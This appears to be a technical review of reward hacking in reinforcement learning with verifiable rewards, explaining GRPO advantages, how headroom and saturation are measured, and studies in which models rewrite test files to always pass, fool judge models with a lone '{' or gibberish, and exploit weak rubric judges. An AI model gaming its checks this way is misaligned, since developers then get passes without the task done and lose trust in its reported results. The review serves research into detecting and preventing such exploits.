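# Reward saturation and remaining headroom as predictors of reward hacking in reinforcement learning

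## Reinforcement learning with automatic checks, and what reward hacking is

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task, a scoring rule rates the attempt, and the training algorithm adjusts the model so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more frequent. Developers of large language models apply it after pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. Software can check the outcomes of many useful tasks, such as mathematics problems with known answers and programs with tests. When the score comes from this check alone, researchers call the method reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). In *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies, Gupta and Joshi (2026) trace the name to a training recipe called Tülu 3 and credit DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, with making the method popular.

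The check is called the verifier. An answer checker extracts the final answer from a response and compares it with a reference. An execution-based checker runs the response, for instance by putting a program through unit tests, which are small scripts that each compare one piece of the program's behaviour with the expected result. A judge is a second language model that reads the response, usually alongside a reference answer, and labels it correct or incorrect. In the simplest design, the reward is 1 if the verifier accepts the response and 0 if it doesn't. Such rewards cost little and need no human labelling. Much of the survey by Gupta and Joshi catalogues ways to game these rewards, which many researchers had assumed would be hard to do.

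### One training step

For example, *The Verification Horizon* (2026), by Alibaba's Qwen team, describes coding tasks built from real changes to GitHub projects, each made to resolve a reported issue. An automated pipeline separates the repair from its tests, restores the project to its earlier, faulty state, and gives the model a description of the problem. When the model has finished, a script runs the tests and returns pass or fail. The team requires the script to fail on the faulty code and pass on the repaired code, which shows that the tests can tell those two versions apart, but not that they can catch every bad repair.

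At the start of a training step, the model makes several complete attempts, called rollouts, at the same task. These rollouts form a group. Shao, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) sampled 64 rollouts per question in *DeepSeekMath*. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) sampled 8 for each of 32 problems in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, for a total of 256 per step. The verifier then scores each rollout 1 or 0.

Next comes a comparison inside the group. Older methods trained a second network, often about as large as the model, to predict how much reward to expect. *DeepSeekMath* introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which drops that network and takes the group's own average as the expectation. Each rollout's advantage is its distance from that average, in units of the group's spread:

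advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Suppose that two rollouts in a group of eight pass, and that the test file sits where the model can edit it.

| Rollout | What the model does | Tests | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Repairs the fault | Pass | 1 | +1.73 |
| 2 | Rewrites the test file so that it always passes | Pass | 1 | +1.73 |
| 3 | Tries to rewrite the test file and breaks it | Fail | 0 | −0.58 |
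| 4 to 8 | Attempts a repair that does not work | Fail | 0 | −0.58 |

The mean reward is 2/8, or 0.25. For rewards of 0 and 1, the standard deviation is the square root of the mean times one minus the mean, here √(0.25 × 0.75) = 0.433. A pass therefore gets an advantage of 0.75/0.433 = 1.73, and a failure gets −0.25/0.433 = −0.58. The advantages in a group always sum to zero, so the two passes at 1.73 balance the six failures at −0.58.

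Lyu and colleagues instead divide by the sample standard deviation, which is slightly larger, so the same pass comes out at 1.62. Dr. GRPO, another variant, does not divide at all, so a pass gets +0.75 and a failure gets −0.25. In all of these versions, a pass counts for more when it is rare in its group, and a group whose rollouts all pass or all fail (a uniform group) gives no learning signal, because every reward equals the mean. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) points out that this is true no matter how many of the rollouts were wrong.

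At the end of the step, GRPO assigns a rollout's advantage to every token (a word or a fragment of one) in it. It then adjusts the model's parameters to make tokens with a positive advantage more probable in their context and tokens with a negative advantage less probable. Two mechanisms limit this adjustment. First, the algorithm compares each token's new probability with its probability at the time of sampling, and stops crediting changes beyond a set ratio; Lyu and colleagues set the limits at 20% down and 28% up. Second, Shao and colleagues penalised the model for drifting away from a reference copy of itself, though some later recipes omit this penalty. Both mechanisms limit the size of the change regardless of whether the rollout was honest.

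Rollouts 1 and 2 in the table thus receive the same reinforcement per token, although one repaired the program and the other disabled the check. Under GRPO with rewards of 0 and 1, according to *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (2026), all accepted responses in a group share one advantage and all rejected ones share another, so the objective does not depend on how the model divides its attempts among different kinds of accepted response. The update makes rollouts 4 to 8 less likely, even if one of them was a single line short of a working repair. The original formula also averages over the tokens of each rollout, so a very short rollout, as some exploits are, concentrates its share of the update on a few tokens. Dr. GRPO also removes that averaging.

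### What counts as reward hacking

Reward hacking is earning reward without accomplishing the intended task. An exploit is a particular way of doing this, such as rewriting the tests.

Wu and Tang (2026), in *From Rebound to Remedy*, deliberately induced test tampering. They trained two small models, Phi-4-mini-instruct and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, on LeetCode programming puzzles. The reward was 0.5 for code that compiled and a further 3 for code that passed every test. The models also had permission to overwrite the function that ran the tests, though no prompt suggested doing so. Both learned to replace the function's checks with print statements, which cannot fail. By the end of training, Phi-4-mini tampered with the tests in 99.9% of its attempts on held-out puzzles when it had write access, and it solved 1.2% of those puzzles when it did not. Wu and Tang acknowledge that the open permission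 was a testbed and that a production system would ordinarily lock the tests, so the experiment shows what training reinforces once an exploit is available, but not how often real systems leave one open.

A model can fool a judge without access to any files. In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics problems with a two-part verifier. A rule-based checker graded each answer first, and a judge model then re-graded the answers the checker had rejected. The researchers had fine-tuned the judge to recognise more correct answers, which raised its average recall (the share of correct answers it accepted) from 0.49 to 0.62 on a fixed set of responses. During training, however, the Qwen model learned to exploit the judge. The reward surged after about 450 iterations, but grading by GPT-4o, which the researchers used as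 an independent check, showed no matching gain and later a steep decline. Most of the exploits were a single character such as "{" or a long run of meaningless text, which the judge marked as correct.

Verifiers also make mistakes that nobody exploits. For example, a test suite may omit a case, so that a careless but sincere repair passes. The Qwen team distinguishes ordinary false positives, which are wrong responses accepted passively because of a weakness in the tests, from reward hacking, which involves active exploitation, such as looking up the published fix. Active exploitation need not involve a plan. Gupta and Joshi base the distinction on whether the model can learn to trigger the error, which is what matters for training. If an error occurs at random, the update has no behaviour to reinforce. But an error that depends on some feature of the response, such as an opening phrase,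 can become an exploit if the model produces that feature often enough.

Whether a model learns to exploit a faulty check becomes clear over the course of training. In one study that Gupta and Joshi review, leaky tests for short Python problems inflated training reward by 8.37 points, while accuracy on held-out problems changed by 0.20. The volume of false positives did not grow over 800 steps, so the model had not learned to seek out the error. In another study, training with a verifier that wrongly accepted any response containing the word "python" reduced accuracy on arithmetic tasks from 85.6% to 0.6%.

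*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) calls every accepted wrong response a hack. This suits its mathematics because the reward is the same whether the response is a hack or an ordinary error. But under this broad definition, wrong responses that pass a weak test suite would count as reward hacking even before training had changed the model. The distinction between hacks and ordinary errors is still sometimes unclear in practice, because a model that fits its code only to the visible tests may be exploiting them or may just be writing poor code.

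A second ambiguity is when a whole run counts as reward hacking. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) defines reward hacking as trained reward rising while the true objective falls, which is a stricter condition than some rollouts being hacked. Suppose a run begins with no hacking and raises the share of accepted rollouts from 50% to 70%. If a fifth of the accepted rollouts are hacks by the end, honest passes have still grown from 50% to 56% of all rollouts, but if two fifths are hacks, honest passes have shrunk to 42%. Moya and colleagues derive the general result that correctness falls when the loss from a shift toward hacks outweighs the gain from rising acceptance. A run can therefore contain many hacked rollouts well before any measure of real performance falls.

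### Pass rates, headroom and the question

Four rates are enough to describe a task on which the model sometimes works honestly and sometimes attempts an exploit:

- *p*, the pass rate, is the share of all rollouts that the verifier accepts, honest or hacked.
- *s*, the honest success rate, is the share of honest attempts that the verifier accepts.
- *f*, the exploit acceptance rate, is the share of attempts at the exploit that the verifier accepts.
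- *x*, the exploit share, is the share of all rollouts that attempt the exploit.

They fit together in one line:

*p* = (1 − *x*)*s* + *xf*

In the group of eight above, two rollouts went for the test file and one of them succeeded, so *x* = 0.25 and *f* = 0.5. One honest attempt in six passed, so *s* is about 0.17. The formula returns 0.75 × 0.17 + 0.25 × 0.5, which is the observed pass rate of 0.25. (Eight rollouts give only a rough estimate of any of these rates.)

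The exploit acceptance rate has its own symbol, *f*, because attempts at an exploit often fail. One judge that Lyu and colleagues audited accepted a lone "{" as the answer to 63% of 471 mathematics problems, so *f* is 0.63 for that exploit and that judge. The Qwen team reviewed rollouts in coding environments from which it had already removed several known leaks. Rollouts in which the model tampered with the tests passed 47% of the time, compared with 60% for all rollouts and 72% for those that retrieved an existing solution. Some of the tampering rollouts that passed may also have contained a sound repair, so 47% is not a clean measure of *f*, but tampering still looks like a poor strategy in those environments.

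Headroom is 1 − *p*, the gap between the current pass rate *p* and the maximum of 1. Reward saturation means that average training reward is close to its maximum or has stopped rising. Reward can stop rising well below the maximum, as when a run stalls at a pass rate of 0.4 with a headroom of 0.6.

Headroom also differs from honest headroom, 1 − *s*. If *s* is 0.2 and the model attempts an exploit in 90% of its rollouts, and the exploit always works, the pass rate is 0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.92. Headroom is then only 0.08, while honest headroom is 0.8. A saturated reward curve may therefore be a result of hacking, so finding the two together does not by itself show which caused the other.

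When reward is near its ceiling, more training might have little effect, or it might shift learning toward exploits. In the experiments of *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, rewards based only on the final outcome saturated within a few steps and left the model almost nothing to learn from. But the tasks that remain unsolved late in a run may be the ones on which an exploit is the easiest way to pass. This matters to developers, who must decide how long to train and on what. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has written that reducing reward hacking in reinforcement learning becomes harder as models advance.

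Research suggests three explanations for reward hacking. The first is that saturation itself drives hacking, because continued training against a fixed verifier increasingly rewards the model for exploiting gaps between the verifier and the intended task. *The Verification Horizon* comes closest to this view. The second, from Wu and Tang, is that honest success is scarce. On tasks the model cannot yet solve, an exploit may be the only dependable source of reward. The third is that the training recipe and how often the exploit occurs at the start of training matter more than either saturation or scarcity. Lyu and colleagues supply much of the evidence for this explanation.

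## How headroom is measured for one task and for a batch

To compare these explanations, researchers need to know how much headroom a model has left at each point in a run. They can't observe a task's pass rate *p* directly, so they estimate it from *k*, the number of passes in *G* rollouts.

### One task

The usual estimate of *p* is *k*/*G*, which makes the estimated headroom 1 − *k*/*G*. When the rollouts are independent samples from the same model, both estimates have the same standard error, which is the typical size of the sampling error:

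standard error = √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*G*)

With eight rollouts, the standard error of the estimated pass rate is 0.18 for a task with a true pass rate of 0.5 and 0.11 for a task with a true pass rate of 0.1. On the harder task, the standard error is larger than the pass rate.

The formula becomes misleading when the pass rate is near 0 or 1. Because researchers don't know *p*, they substitute *k*/*G* for it, and if all eight rollouts fail, the calculated standard error is zero, as if the result were certain. The range of pass rates that could plausibly produce eight failures is more informative. The probability of eight failures is (1 − *p*)⁸, which is 66% for a pass rate of 0.05 and still 5% for a pass rate of 0.31. Zero passes out of eight is therefore consistent with both an impossible task and one that the model solves almost a third of the time. Likewise, eight passes out of eight are plausible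 for any pass rate above about 0.69.

Chakma, Sakib and colleagues (2026), in *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?*, worked out how much this noise affects difficulty labels. They sampled a small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, on 1,023 mathematics problems and labelled a problem hard if its pass rate was at most 0.1. They measured agreement between two evaluations of the same model as the number of problems both labelled hard, divided by the number at least one labelled hard. The predicted agreement was 0.63 with 8 rollouts per problem and 0.73 with 16. It reached 0.80 at about 40 rollouts and was projected to reach 0.90 at 242. These rollout counts depend on how many problems lie near the threshold, so they would differ for another model or dataset.

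Sampling a task before training can give more information about it. Lyu and colleagues ran their base model eight times on each of 21,845 problems. They put problems the model solved once or twice in a hard pool (16.6% accuracy on average) and those it solved five to seven times in an easy pool (76.1%). Problems the model never solved went into neither pool. With eight attempts, a problem whose true pass rate is 0.5 has a 14% chance of being placed in the hard pool and a 36% chance of being placed in the easy pool. Eight attempts are enough to build two pools that differ clearly on average, but not to classify a particular problem with confidence.

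Rollouts also accumulate during training, because most tasks come up more than once. Pooling a task's results over several steps reduces the sampling error, but it mixes results from different versions of the model. If a task's pass rate climbs steadily from 0.2 to 0.8, the pooled estimate is 0.5, which overstates the headroom left at the end.

Using only the latest steps avoids that problem but leaves out many tasks. In the training runs of Chakma and colleagues, a typical task came up about seven times in 120 steps, and the last ten steps covered only 60 of the 156 tasks that earlier work had called unlearnable. The researchers instead fitted a line to each task's rewards over the whole run. The pass rate on the supposedly unlearnable tasks rose slowly, by 0.04 per 100 steps, compared with 0.38 for easy tasks.

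### A batch of tasks

The simplest measure for a batch is mean headroom, the average of 1 − *p* over its tasks. When rewards are 0 or 1, this equals one minus the mean reward, which training software usually logs. It is fairly precise even with small groups, since 32 tasks with 8 rollouts each give 256 rollouts and a sampling error of at most 0.03. But it doesn't show how headroom is spread across tasks.

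Two batches with a mean reward of 0.8 can have different pass rates on individual tasks. In the even batch, the model passes every task 80% of the time. In the split batch, it always solves 80% of the tasks and never solves the other 20%. The table assumes groups of eight.

| Measure | Even batch | Split batch |
|---|---|---|
| Mean reward | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Mean headroom | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Distribution of pass rates | All at 0.8 | 80% at 1, 20% at 0 |
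| Mean of *p*(1 − *p*) | 0.16 | 0 |
| Groups that all pass | 16.8% | 80% |
| Groups that all fail | Almost none | 20% |
| Uniform groups in total | 16.8% | 100% |

The variance of the reward on a single task is *p*(1 − *p*), which is largest at *p* = 0.5 and zero when the model always passes or always fails. Across a batch, the total variance is the average variance within tasks plus the variance of the pass rates between tasks. Both batches have a total variance of 0.16, all of it within tasks in the even batch and between tasks in the split batch. GRPO compares rollouts only with others on the same task, so it can't use the variance between tasks.

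Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, make this connection exact for rewards of 0 and 1. They prove that a GRPO update on one group equals the standard deviation of the group's rewards multiplied by the contrast between its passing and failing rollouts. Under Dr. GRPO, which skips the division by the standard deviation, the multiplier is the variance. The mean of *p*(1 − *p*) is therefore a direct indicator of how much a batch can still teach. (Estimates from small groups come out slightly low on average, and multiplying by *G*/(*G* − 1), or 8/7 for groups of eight, corrects this.)

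The share of uniform groups is easier to log because it needs no estimate of *p*. For a task with pass rate *p*, the probability of a uniform group is

*p*^*G* + (1 − *p*)^*G*

where the two terms are the chances that every rollout passes and that every rollout fails. According to *Rollout Pass-Rate Control* (2026), a group of eight is mixed 99% of the time at a pass rate of 0.5, 90% of the time at 0.25 and 66% of the time at 0.125.

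In the even batch, training can still raise the pass rate on every task. In the split batch, training has nothing to learn from until a rollout passes one of the unsolved tasks, either legitimately or through an exploit. If the mean reward stays at 0.8 for many steps, only the other measures distinguish the two cases.

Real training sets fall between the two. Bay and Yearick analysed Big-Math, a set of 215,608 mathematics problems that the model Llama-3.1-8B had attempted 64 times each. The model never solved 4.0% of the problems and always solved 7.2%, yet 44% of groups of 8 rollouts would be uniform, as would 17% of groups of 64. Bay and Yearick say the 11.2% at the extremes give no signal at any group size. That is too strong for the unsolved problems, because a model with a 1% pass rate on a problem would fail all 64 attempts about half the time.

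Coding tasks may be closer to the split batch. *SWE-Master* (2026) describes 3 to 12 rollouts on each of many software issues, most of which the model either always solved or always failed. But such small samples exaggerate the split. With three rollouts, a task with a pass rate of 0.5 produces all passes or all failures a quarter of the time.

The total share of uniform groups can also be misleading, because all-pass and all-fail groups have opposite meanings. The share can fall or rise as a model improves. In an experiment with simulated household tasks, *Selective Rollout* (2026) reports that the share averaged 42% and drifted down as the model began to succeed on tasks it had been failing. In a simulated run by Bay and Yearick, the share rose toward 100% as the model mastered its tasks.

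In the practitioner's book *What Broke & Why*, Verma (2026) describes a case in which this nearly led to a wrong decision. A 32-billion-parameter model was training on hard competition mathematics, and on about 70% of steps, every rollout failed. The model seemed to have stopped learning, and Verma's team had drafted the decision to stop the run. But the mean reward on the remaining steps was 0.48, so the model was still learning from some tasks.

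Verma's rule for interpreting a flat reward curve is to check how many groups are uniform. If most are, the run has lost its signal and needs a different reward. If groups still vary and the average is near a sensible ceiling, the run has saturated. This rule can misclassify a saturated run as one that has lost its signal. When every task has a pass rate of 0.95, 66% of groups of eight are uniform because the model almost always succeeds. Logging all-pass and all-fail groups separately avoids this error.

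A group with uniform verdicts can also produce a nonzero update if the reward has other components. Suppose all eight rollouts are correct, but one earns 0.99 rather than 1 because of a small length penalty. Dividing by the group's tiny standard deviation gives that rollout an advantage of −2.65, the same as if it had failed outright. The coding company Cursor says in its *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) that it omits the division because of this kind of distortion.

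### How filtering changes the logged reward

Uniform groups waste computation, so many developers remove them. *DAPO* (Yu, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) introduced dynamic sampling, in which the system keeps sampling tasks and discarding uniform groups at each step until the batch is full of mixed ones. The researchers had found that the number of all-pass groups kept growing during training, leaving fewer useful tasks in each batch. When they added dynamic sampling to a recipe that already had their other changes, the score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, rose from 42 to 50.

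The mean reward of the filtered batch, however, is a poor measure of saturation. With groups of eight, every group left after filtering has between one and seven passes, so the mean cannot exceed 0.875. If the model passes every task 99% of the time, the filtered mean is 0.87, and the apparent headroom is 13 times the true headroom.

The filtered mean can also stay flat while the model improves. For example, if a model always solves 700 of 1,000 tasks, solves 200 half the time and never solves 100, its mean reward over all tasks is 0.8. The filter keeps only tasks from the 200 it sometimes solves, so the filtered mean is 0.5. If the model then learns to always solve 150 of those 200, the mean over all tasks rises to 0.875, but the filtered mean is still 0.5.

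Dynamic sampling also changes what counts as a step. *Single-stream Policy Optimization* (2025) points out that reported steps are usually model updates, and that the number of sampling rounds may be several times larger. It also derives the expected number of rollouts needed to see at least one pass and one failure on a task as 1/(*p*(1 − *p*)) − 1, which is 3 at a pass rate of 0.5, 20 at 0.95 and 100 at 0.99. Each logged step can therefore involve much more sampling as a run approaches saturation. Two studies' figures for the step at which hacking began are comparable only if both count steps in the same way.

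A related method, pass-rate filtering, removes tasks whose estimated pass rate falls outside a chosen range, either before training, during it, or both. *Efficient Agentic Reasoning Through Self-Regulated Simulative Planning* (2026) describes sampling questions up to 16 times before training and keeping those with 1 to 15 successes, then filtering the remaining data again with later versions of the model. With 16 attempts, a question with a true pass rate of 5% has a 44% chance of being removed because the model fails every time.

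Other recent training reports set the limits differently. *P1-VL* (2026), which describes a model for physics olympiad problems, removed problems with a pass rate above 0.7. The *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026) describes removing both overly easy software tasks and "noisy failure cases". The recipe in *Logics-STEM* (2026) ignores groups with an average score below 0.1 or above 0.95 during training. Runs tended to collapse early when the developers switched off both this filter and a companion filter on length, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of either one.

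*ReNCE* (2026) has the strictest of these limits. Its best-performing setting uses only groups in which at least half the rollouts fail, so the mean reward of a batch can't exceed 0.5, however capable the model becomes. The recipe also permanently removes tasks with a pass rate above 0.8, so even the reward measured before the per-step filter no longer covers the original task set.

Some developers deliberately change the difficulty of the batches during training. In training *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), NVIDIA removed the tasks that the starting model always passed, then moved from easier to harder tasks over the run. When progress levelled off, it measured the pass rates again with the best model so far and built a new schedule. The logged reward then depends on the choice of tasks as well as the model's ability, so a flat or falling curve doesn't necessarily mean that learning has stopped.

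Measuring headroom requires fresh pass rates because they quickly become outdated. *Train at Moving Edge* (2026) describes a system that selects tasks using their past results and then checks them with the current model. Most of the tasks that failed this check had become too easy. Estimates from before training would therefore tend to overstate the headroom late in a run.

Developers can measure saturation over the whole task set by logging rewards before discarding any groups, as Chakma and colleagues did. If developers have also removed tasks permanently, they need to test the current model on a fixed random sample of the original set. Even then, a high reward shows only that the model does well on the training tasks under the training verifier. Yu and colleagues found that the final training reward often correlated only weakly with accuracy on separate validation problems.

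### What the remaining headroom consists of

An accurate estimate of 1 − *p* still doesn't reveal how much honest work could gain. Let *c* be the highest rate at which honest work could pass a task's verifier. For a sound task *c* is 1, and for a task whose tests reject every honest solution it is 0. The relation between *p*, *s*, *x* and *f* given earlier then becomes

1 − *p* = (*c* − *s*) + (1 − *c*) − *x*(*f* − *s*)

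Here *c* − *s* is reachable headroom, the reward still open to honest work. The next term, 1 − *c*, is unreachable headroom, which exists because the task is broken or impossible. Together they make up honest headroom, 1 − *s*. The last term is hidden headroom, the amount by which accepted hacks have raised the pass rate above the honest success rate. (If the exploit fails more often than honest work does, this term is negative, and logged headroom overstates honest headroom.)

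Suppose a batch has 100 tasks and a mean reward of 0.8. The model solves 70 tasks honestly and passes 10 sound tasks with an exploit. Of the 20 it fails, 8 are sound and 12 are broken. The model could still learn to solve 18 tasks honestly, the 8 sound tasks it failed and the 10 it exploited, so reachable headroom is 0.18. Unreachable headroom is 0.12, from the broken tasks, and hidden headroom is 0.10, from the exploited ones. The logged headroom is 0.18 + 0.12 − 0.10 = 0.20. The reward log would look the same if all 80 passes were honest and all 20 failures were on sound tasks, so separating the three components requires evidence from outside the log.

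In *The Verification Horizon*, the Qwen team provides evidence about unreachable headroom. They built a judge, a language model that can explore a coding task's files, run commands and read its tests. The judge decides whether the instructions are clear enough to act on and whether the tests match them. Some tasks failed badly on both counts. For example, some instructions referred to private Slack discussions, and some tests required the program to reproduce a typo.

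The researchers then grouped tasks by how often one of their models solved them. Low-quality tasks made up a much larger fraction of the group that the model never solved, while high-quality tasks dominated the groups with high solve rates. A pass rate of zero is therefore often a sign of a defective task as well as a difficult one. The quality judge is imperfect, particularly at deciding whether tests match instructions, where its best F1 score (which combines precision and recall) was 81 out of 100 against human labels. If it also tends to rate difficult tasks as low-quality, it would exaggerate the link between low quality and low solve rates.

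The team next compared reinforcement learning with and without the quality filter. The filtered data gave better results on two coding benchmarks, SWE-bench Multilingual and SWE-bench Pro, and similar results on a third, SWE-bench Verified. This suggests that the defective tasks took up training effort but the model learned little from them. The comparison measured coding performance, so it doesn't establish whether removing these tasks also reduced hacking.

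Broken tasks make up a growing share of the failures as a model improves. If 100 of 1,000 tasks are broken and the model also fails 400 sound tasks early in training, broken tasks are a fifth of its failures. Once it fails only 50 sound tasks, they are two thirds. Late in such a run, the model can gain most of the remaining headroom only through an exploit.

Yet a lack of reward during training doesn't prove that a task is broken. Chakma and colleagues examined 218 problems excluded from the published definition of "unlearnable" because at least one training run never earned reward on them. The model later solved 116 of them at least once in 128 samples each. A filter that removes every task with a pass rate of zero thus discards difficult but sound tasks along with broken ones. *P1-VL* tried to separate the sound tasks from the broken ones by putting problems with no successes through a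 recovery process that used another model.

Tests can be too loose as well as too restrictive. *Arctic-SWE* (2026) used a language model to review coding tasks whose tests already distinguished the faulty code from the reference repair. The model judged the tests too loose in 30.0% of the tasks and either too loose or too restrictive in 47.6%, which leaves about 18% for the restrictive ones. Restrictive tests create unreachable headroom because they reject valid solutions, while loose tests can hide honest headroom by accepting wrong ones.

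Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, tested for loose checks directly by asking a language model to write incorrect patches. On 14 of 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, at least one incorrect patch passed the tests. Among tasks that human developers had rated as similarly difficult, the pass rates of 134 systems that had attempted the benchmark averaged 14 percentage points higher on the vulnerable tasks than on the rest.

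This gap is consistent with hidden headroom but doesn't measure how much there is. Rajan didn't establish which of the systems' accepted patches were wrong, and the vulnerable tasks may have been easier in ways that the human ratings missed. The large number of systems does little to rule this out, because they all attempted the same 14 vulnerable tasks, which came from two software projects.

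## The view that reward near its ceiling turns training toward exploits

According to the saturation argument, reachable headroom shrinks as a model learns the tasks it is able to learn, so each further stretch of training turns fewer failures into honest passes. Training still reinforces any behaviour that turns failures into passes, including exploits. The remaining tasks are mostly too hard for the model or broken, but an exploit may work on either kind because it doesn't depend on solving the task. Exploits are therefore the only way to earn most of the remaining reward, and later gains are more likely to come from hacks.

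Suppose a model learns to pass 315 more tasks early in a run, 300 honestly and 15 with an exploit. In a late stretch of the same length, it learns to pass 25 more, 10 honestly and 15 with an exploit. Exploits have gone from about 5% of new passes to 60%, even though the model is picking them up no faster than before.

The example supports the modest claim that hacks make up a growing share of late gains. A stronger claim is that being near the ceiling makes hacking more frequent. This could happen if an exploit also replaced honest work on tasks the model already solves. The reward would barely change, so hacking could grow well beyond the remaining headroom. But training also weakens near the ceiling. Most groups become uniform, and in the equations of Moya and colleagues, the balance between hacks and honest passes shifts at a rate proportional to *p*(1 − *p*), which approaches zero as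 the pass rate *p* approaches 1. The stronger claim needs a reason why training would still favour the exploit when so little reward is at stake.

### The Qwen team's claim about fixed verifiers

Researchers usually defend parts of this argument rather than the whole. In *The Verification Horizon* (June 2026), the Qwen team argues that "no fixed reward function can remain effective as policy capability continues to grow", where the policy is the model being trained. The team reasons that any verifier is only a proxy for what the user wants, so reward hacking is an inevitable consequence of sustained optimisation toward an imperfect objective.

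They describe a cycle in which a new verifier gives useful guidance at first, but the model then outgrows it and may begin to hack. Developers improve the verifier, which restores the guidance until the model outgrows it again. They conclude that developers have to keep rebuilding the verifier as the model improves, a process they call co-evolution.

In their work on web pages, for example, some judges scored a page from its source code and screenshots, and the model exploited them by writing longer and longer code. The team built another judge that operates the page in a live browser and scores what happens. Training with this judge gave higher test scores, and output length stayed stable. The comparison shows that a better verifier can remove an exploit, although it used separate runs with different judges rather than one run in which the judge changed as the model improved.

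The Qwen team, unlike proponents of the saturation argument, attributes the danger to the model's ability relative to the verifier, whatever the current reward. A capable model might find a leaked solution when its pass rate is only 0.4. The team also treats hacking and saturation as separate ways a verifier can fail. If a verifier accepts nearly everything from a strong model that solves the tasks legitimately, it no longer provides a useful training signal, even though the model hasn't hacked it. In the team's own coding runs, clean performance fell late in training even as the pass rate could keep rising, which fits both accounts.

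### Earlier work on learned rewards

The idea that too much optimisation spoils a reward is older than RLVR. Before automatic checks became common, developers often trained a reward model, a network that learns from human comparisons to score responses. In 2022, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton published *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, which measured the effect of training a model against such scores. They used a separate reward model as a stand-in for true quality. According to the summary in *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024), true quality eventually fell as optimisation against small reward models increased.

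This resembles the saturation argument, but a typical reward model has no maximum score, so headroom is undefined. Two responses also rarely receive exactly the same score, so groups almost never become uniform and the learning signal doesn't fade in the same way. Overoptimisation of this kind depends on how far training has moved the model from its starting point and on where the score is wrong. *Catastrophic Goodhart* proves that errors would not cause the decline if they were unrelated to true quality and rarely extreme. The reward models it examined rarely made extreme errors, so it suggests that the features that earned undeserved scores also made the responses worse.

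*Chasing the Tail* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to the saturation argument by showing why errors at the top of the scale matter most. In its model, optimisation multiplies the probability of each response by exp(*r*/*β*), where *r* is the response's score and *β* sets the penalty for moving away from the starting model. If scores start evenly spread between 0 and 1, the top tenth of the scale accounts for 15% of responses when *β* is 1 and 63% when *β* is 0.1. A reward that misranks the best responses can therefore look adequate under light optimisation (large *β*) but fail badly under heavy optimisation (small *β*).

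But this result concerns a graded score that has to separate excellent responses from very good ones. A pass/fail verifier gives every accepted response the same score, so on any one task the formula multiplies the probabilities of hacks and honest passes by the same factor. The ratio between them stays the same however strong the optimisation is. Practical training can depart from this ideal solution, but the theory gives no reason to expect a shift toward exploits near a pass rate of 1.

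### Reward that rises while quality stalls

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, May 2026) provides the most detailed evidence that reward gains come increasingly from exploits. The researchers trained models to answer open-ended questions in medicine and science, for which no simple test exists. Each question came with a rubric, a list of weighted criteria such as naming a particular diagnosis or advising the reader to see a doctor. A judge model decided whether the response met each criterion, and the reward was the weighted share of criteria met, from 0 to 1.

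The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO in four main runs, one with a weak judge and one with a strong judge in each subject, with otherwise identical settings. A panel of three more capable models, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, graded the responses for evaluation, but their grades were not used in the training reward.

Every 25 training steps, the researchers tested the model on 300 held-out questions and identified the criteria that the training judge credited but hadn't at the previous checkpoint. They defined the exploitation rate as the fraction of these new credits, by rubric weight, that all three panel members rejected. This measure is conservative because it excludes any credit that even one panel member accepted.

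| Subject | Training judge | Agreement with the panel before training | New credits that the panel rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | GPT-4o-mini (weak) | 82.9% | Rose from 39% to 65% |
| Medicine | GPT-OSS-120B (strong) | 92.1% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| Science | GPT-4o-mini (weak) | 75.8% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| Science | GPT-OSS-120B (strong) | 92.1% | 19–28%, no upward trend |

With the weak judge, the training reward rose sharply while the panel's reward improved much less and levelled off. HealthBench, an outside test made up of medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians, confirmed the loss of quality. The model trained with the weak judge improved from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200, then slipped to 0.277 by step 450, while the model trained with the strong judge reached 0.319 and ended at 0.316. The exploitation rate rose similarly, by about 25 points, in larger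 models with 14 and 32 billion parameters trained on the medical questions with the weak judge. The researchers ran each configuration only once, so they couldn't measure how much the results vary between runs.

The exploitation rate is a share of new credits, so it can rise because wrong credits increase or because right ones decrease, as in the example of the 25 late passes. If a model gained 39 wrong credits and 61 right ones early on, then 39 wrong and 21 right later, the rate would rise from 39% to 65% with no increase in wrong credits. Mahmoud and colleagues describe training as producing more of the same errors, which suggests that the number of wrong credits also grew.

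They also sorted 53,447 instances of wrongly given credit by cause. In 36%, the judge accepted a response that met only part of a criterion. In 35%, it credited something the response had only implied, and in 29% it accepted a loose match, such as a related but different concept. These proportions barely changed over training. The model seems to have become better at triggering errors the judge was already making, rather than turning to new exploits once honest improvement became difficult.

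### Was the reward near its ceiling?

The panel's scores show that much room for genuine improvement remained when these gains went wrong, since the panel's reward had stalled at less than half of the maximum. In the medical run with the weak judge, it rose from 0.25 to a peak of 0.38 and ended at 0.36. In science, it rose from 0.30 to 0.36 and ended at 0.35. The model was capable of better answers. When the researchers showed it the rubric before it answered, the panel's reward averaged 0.81 in medicine and 0.67 in science.

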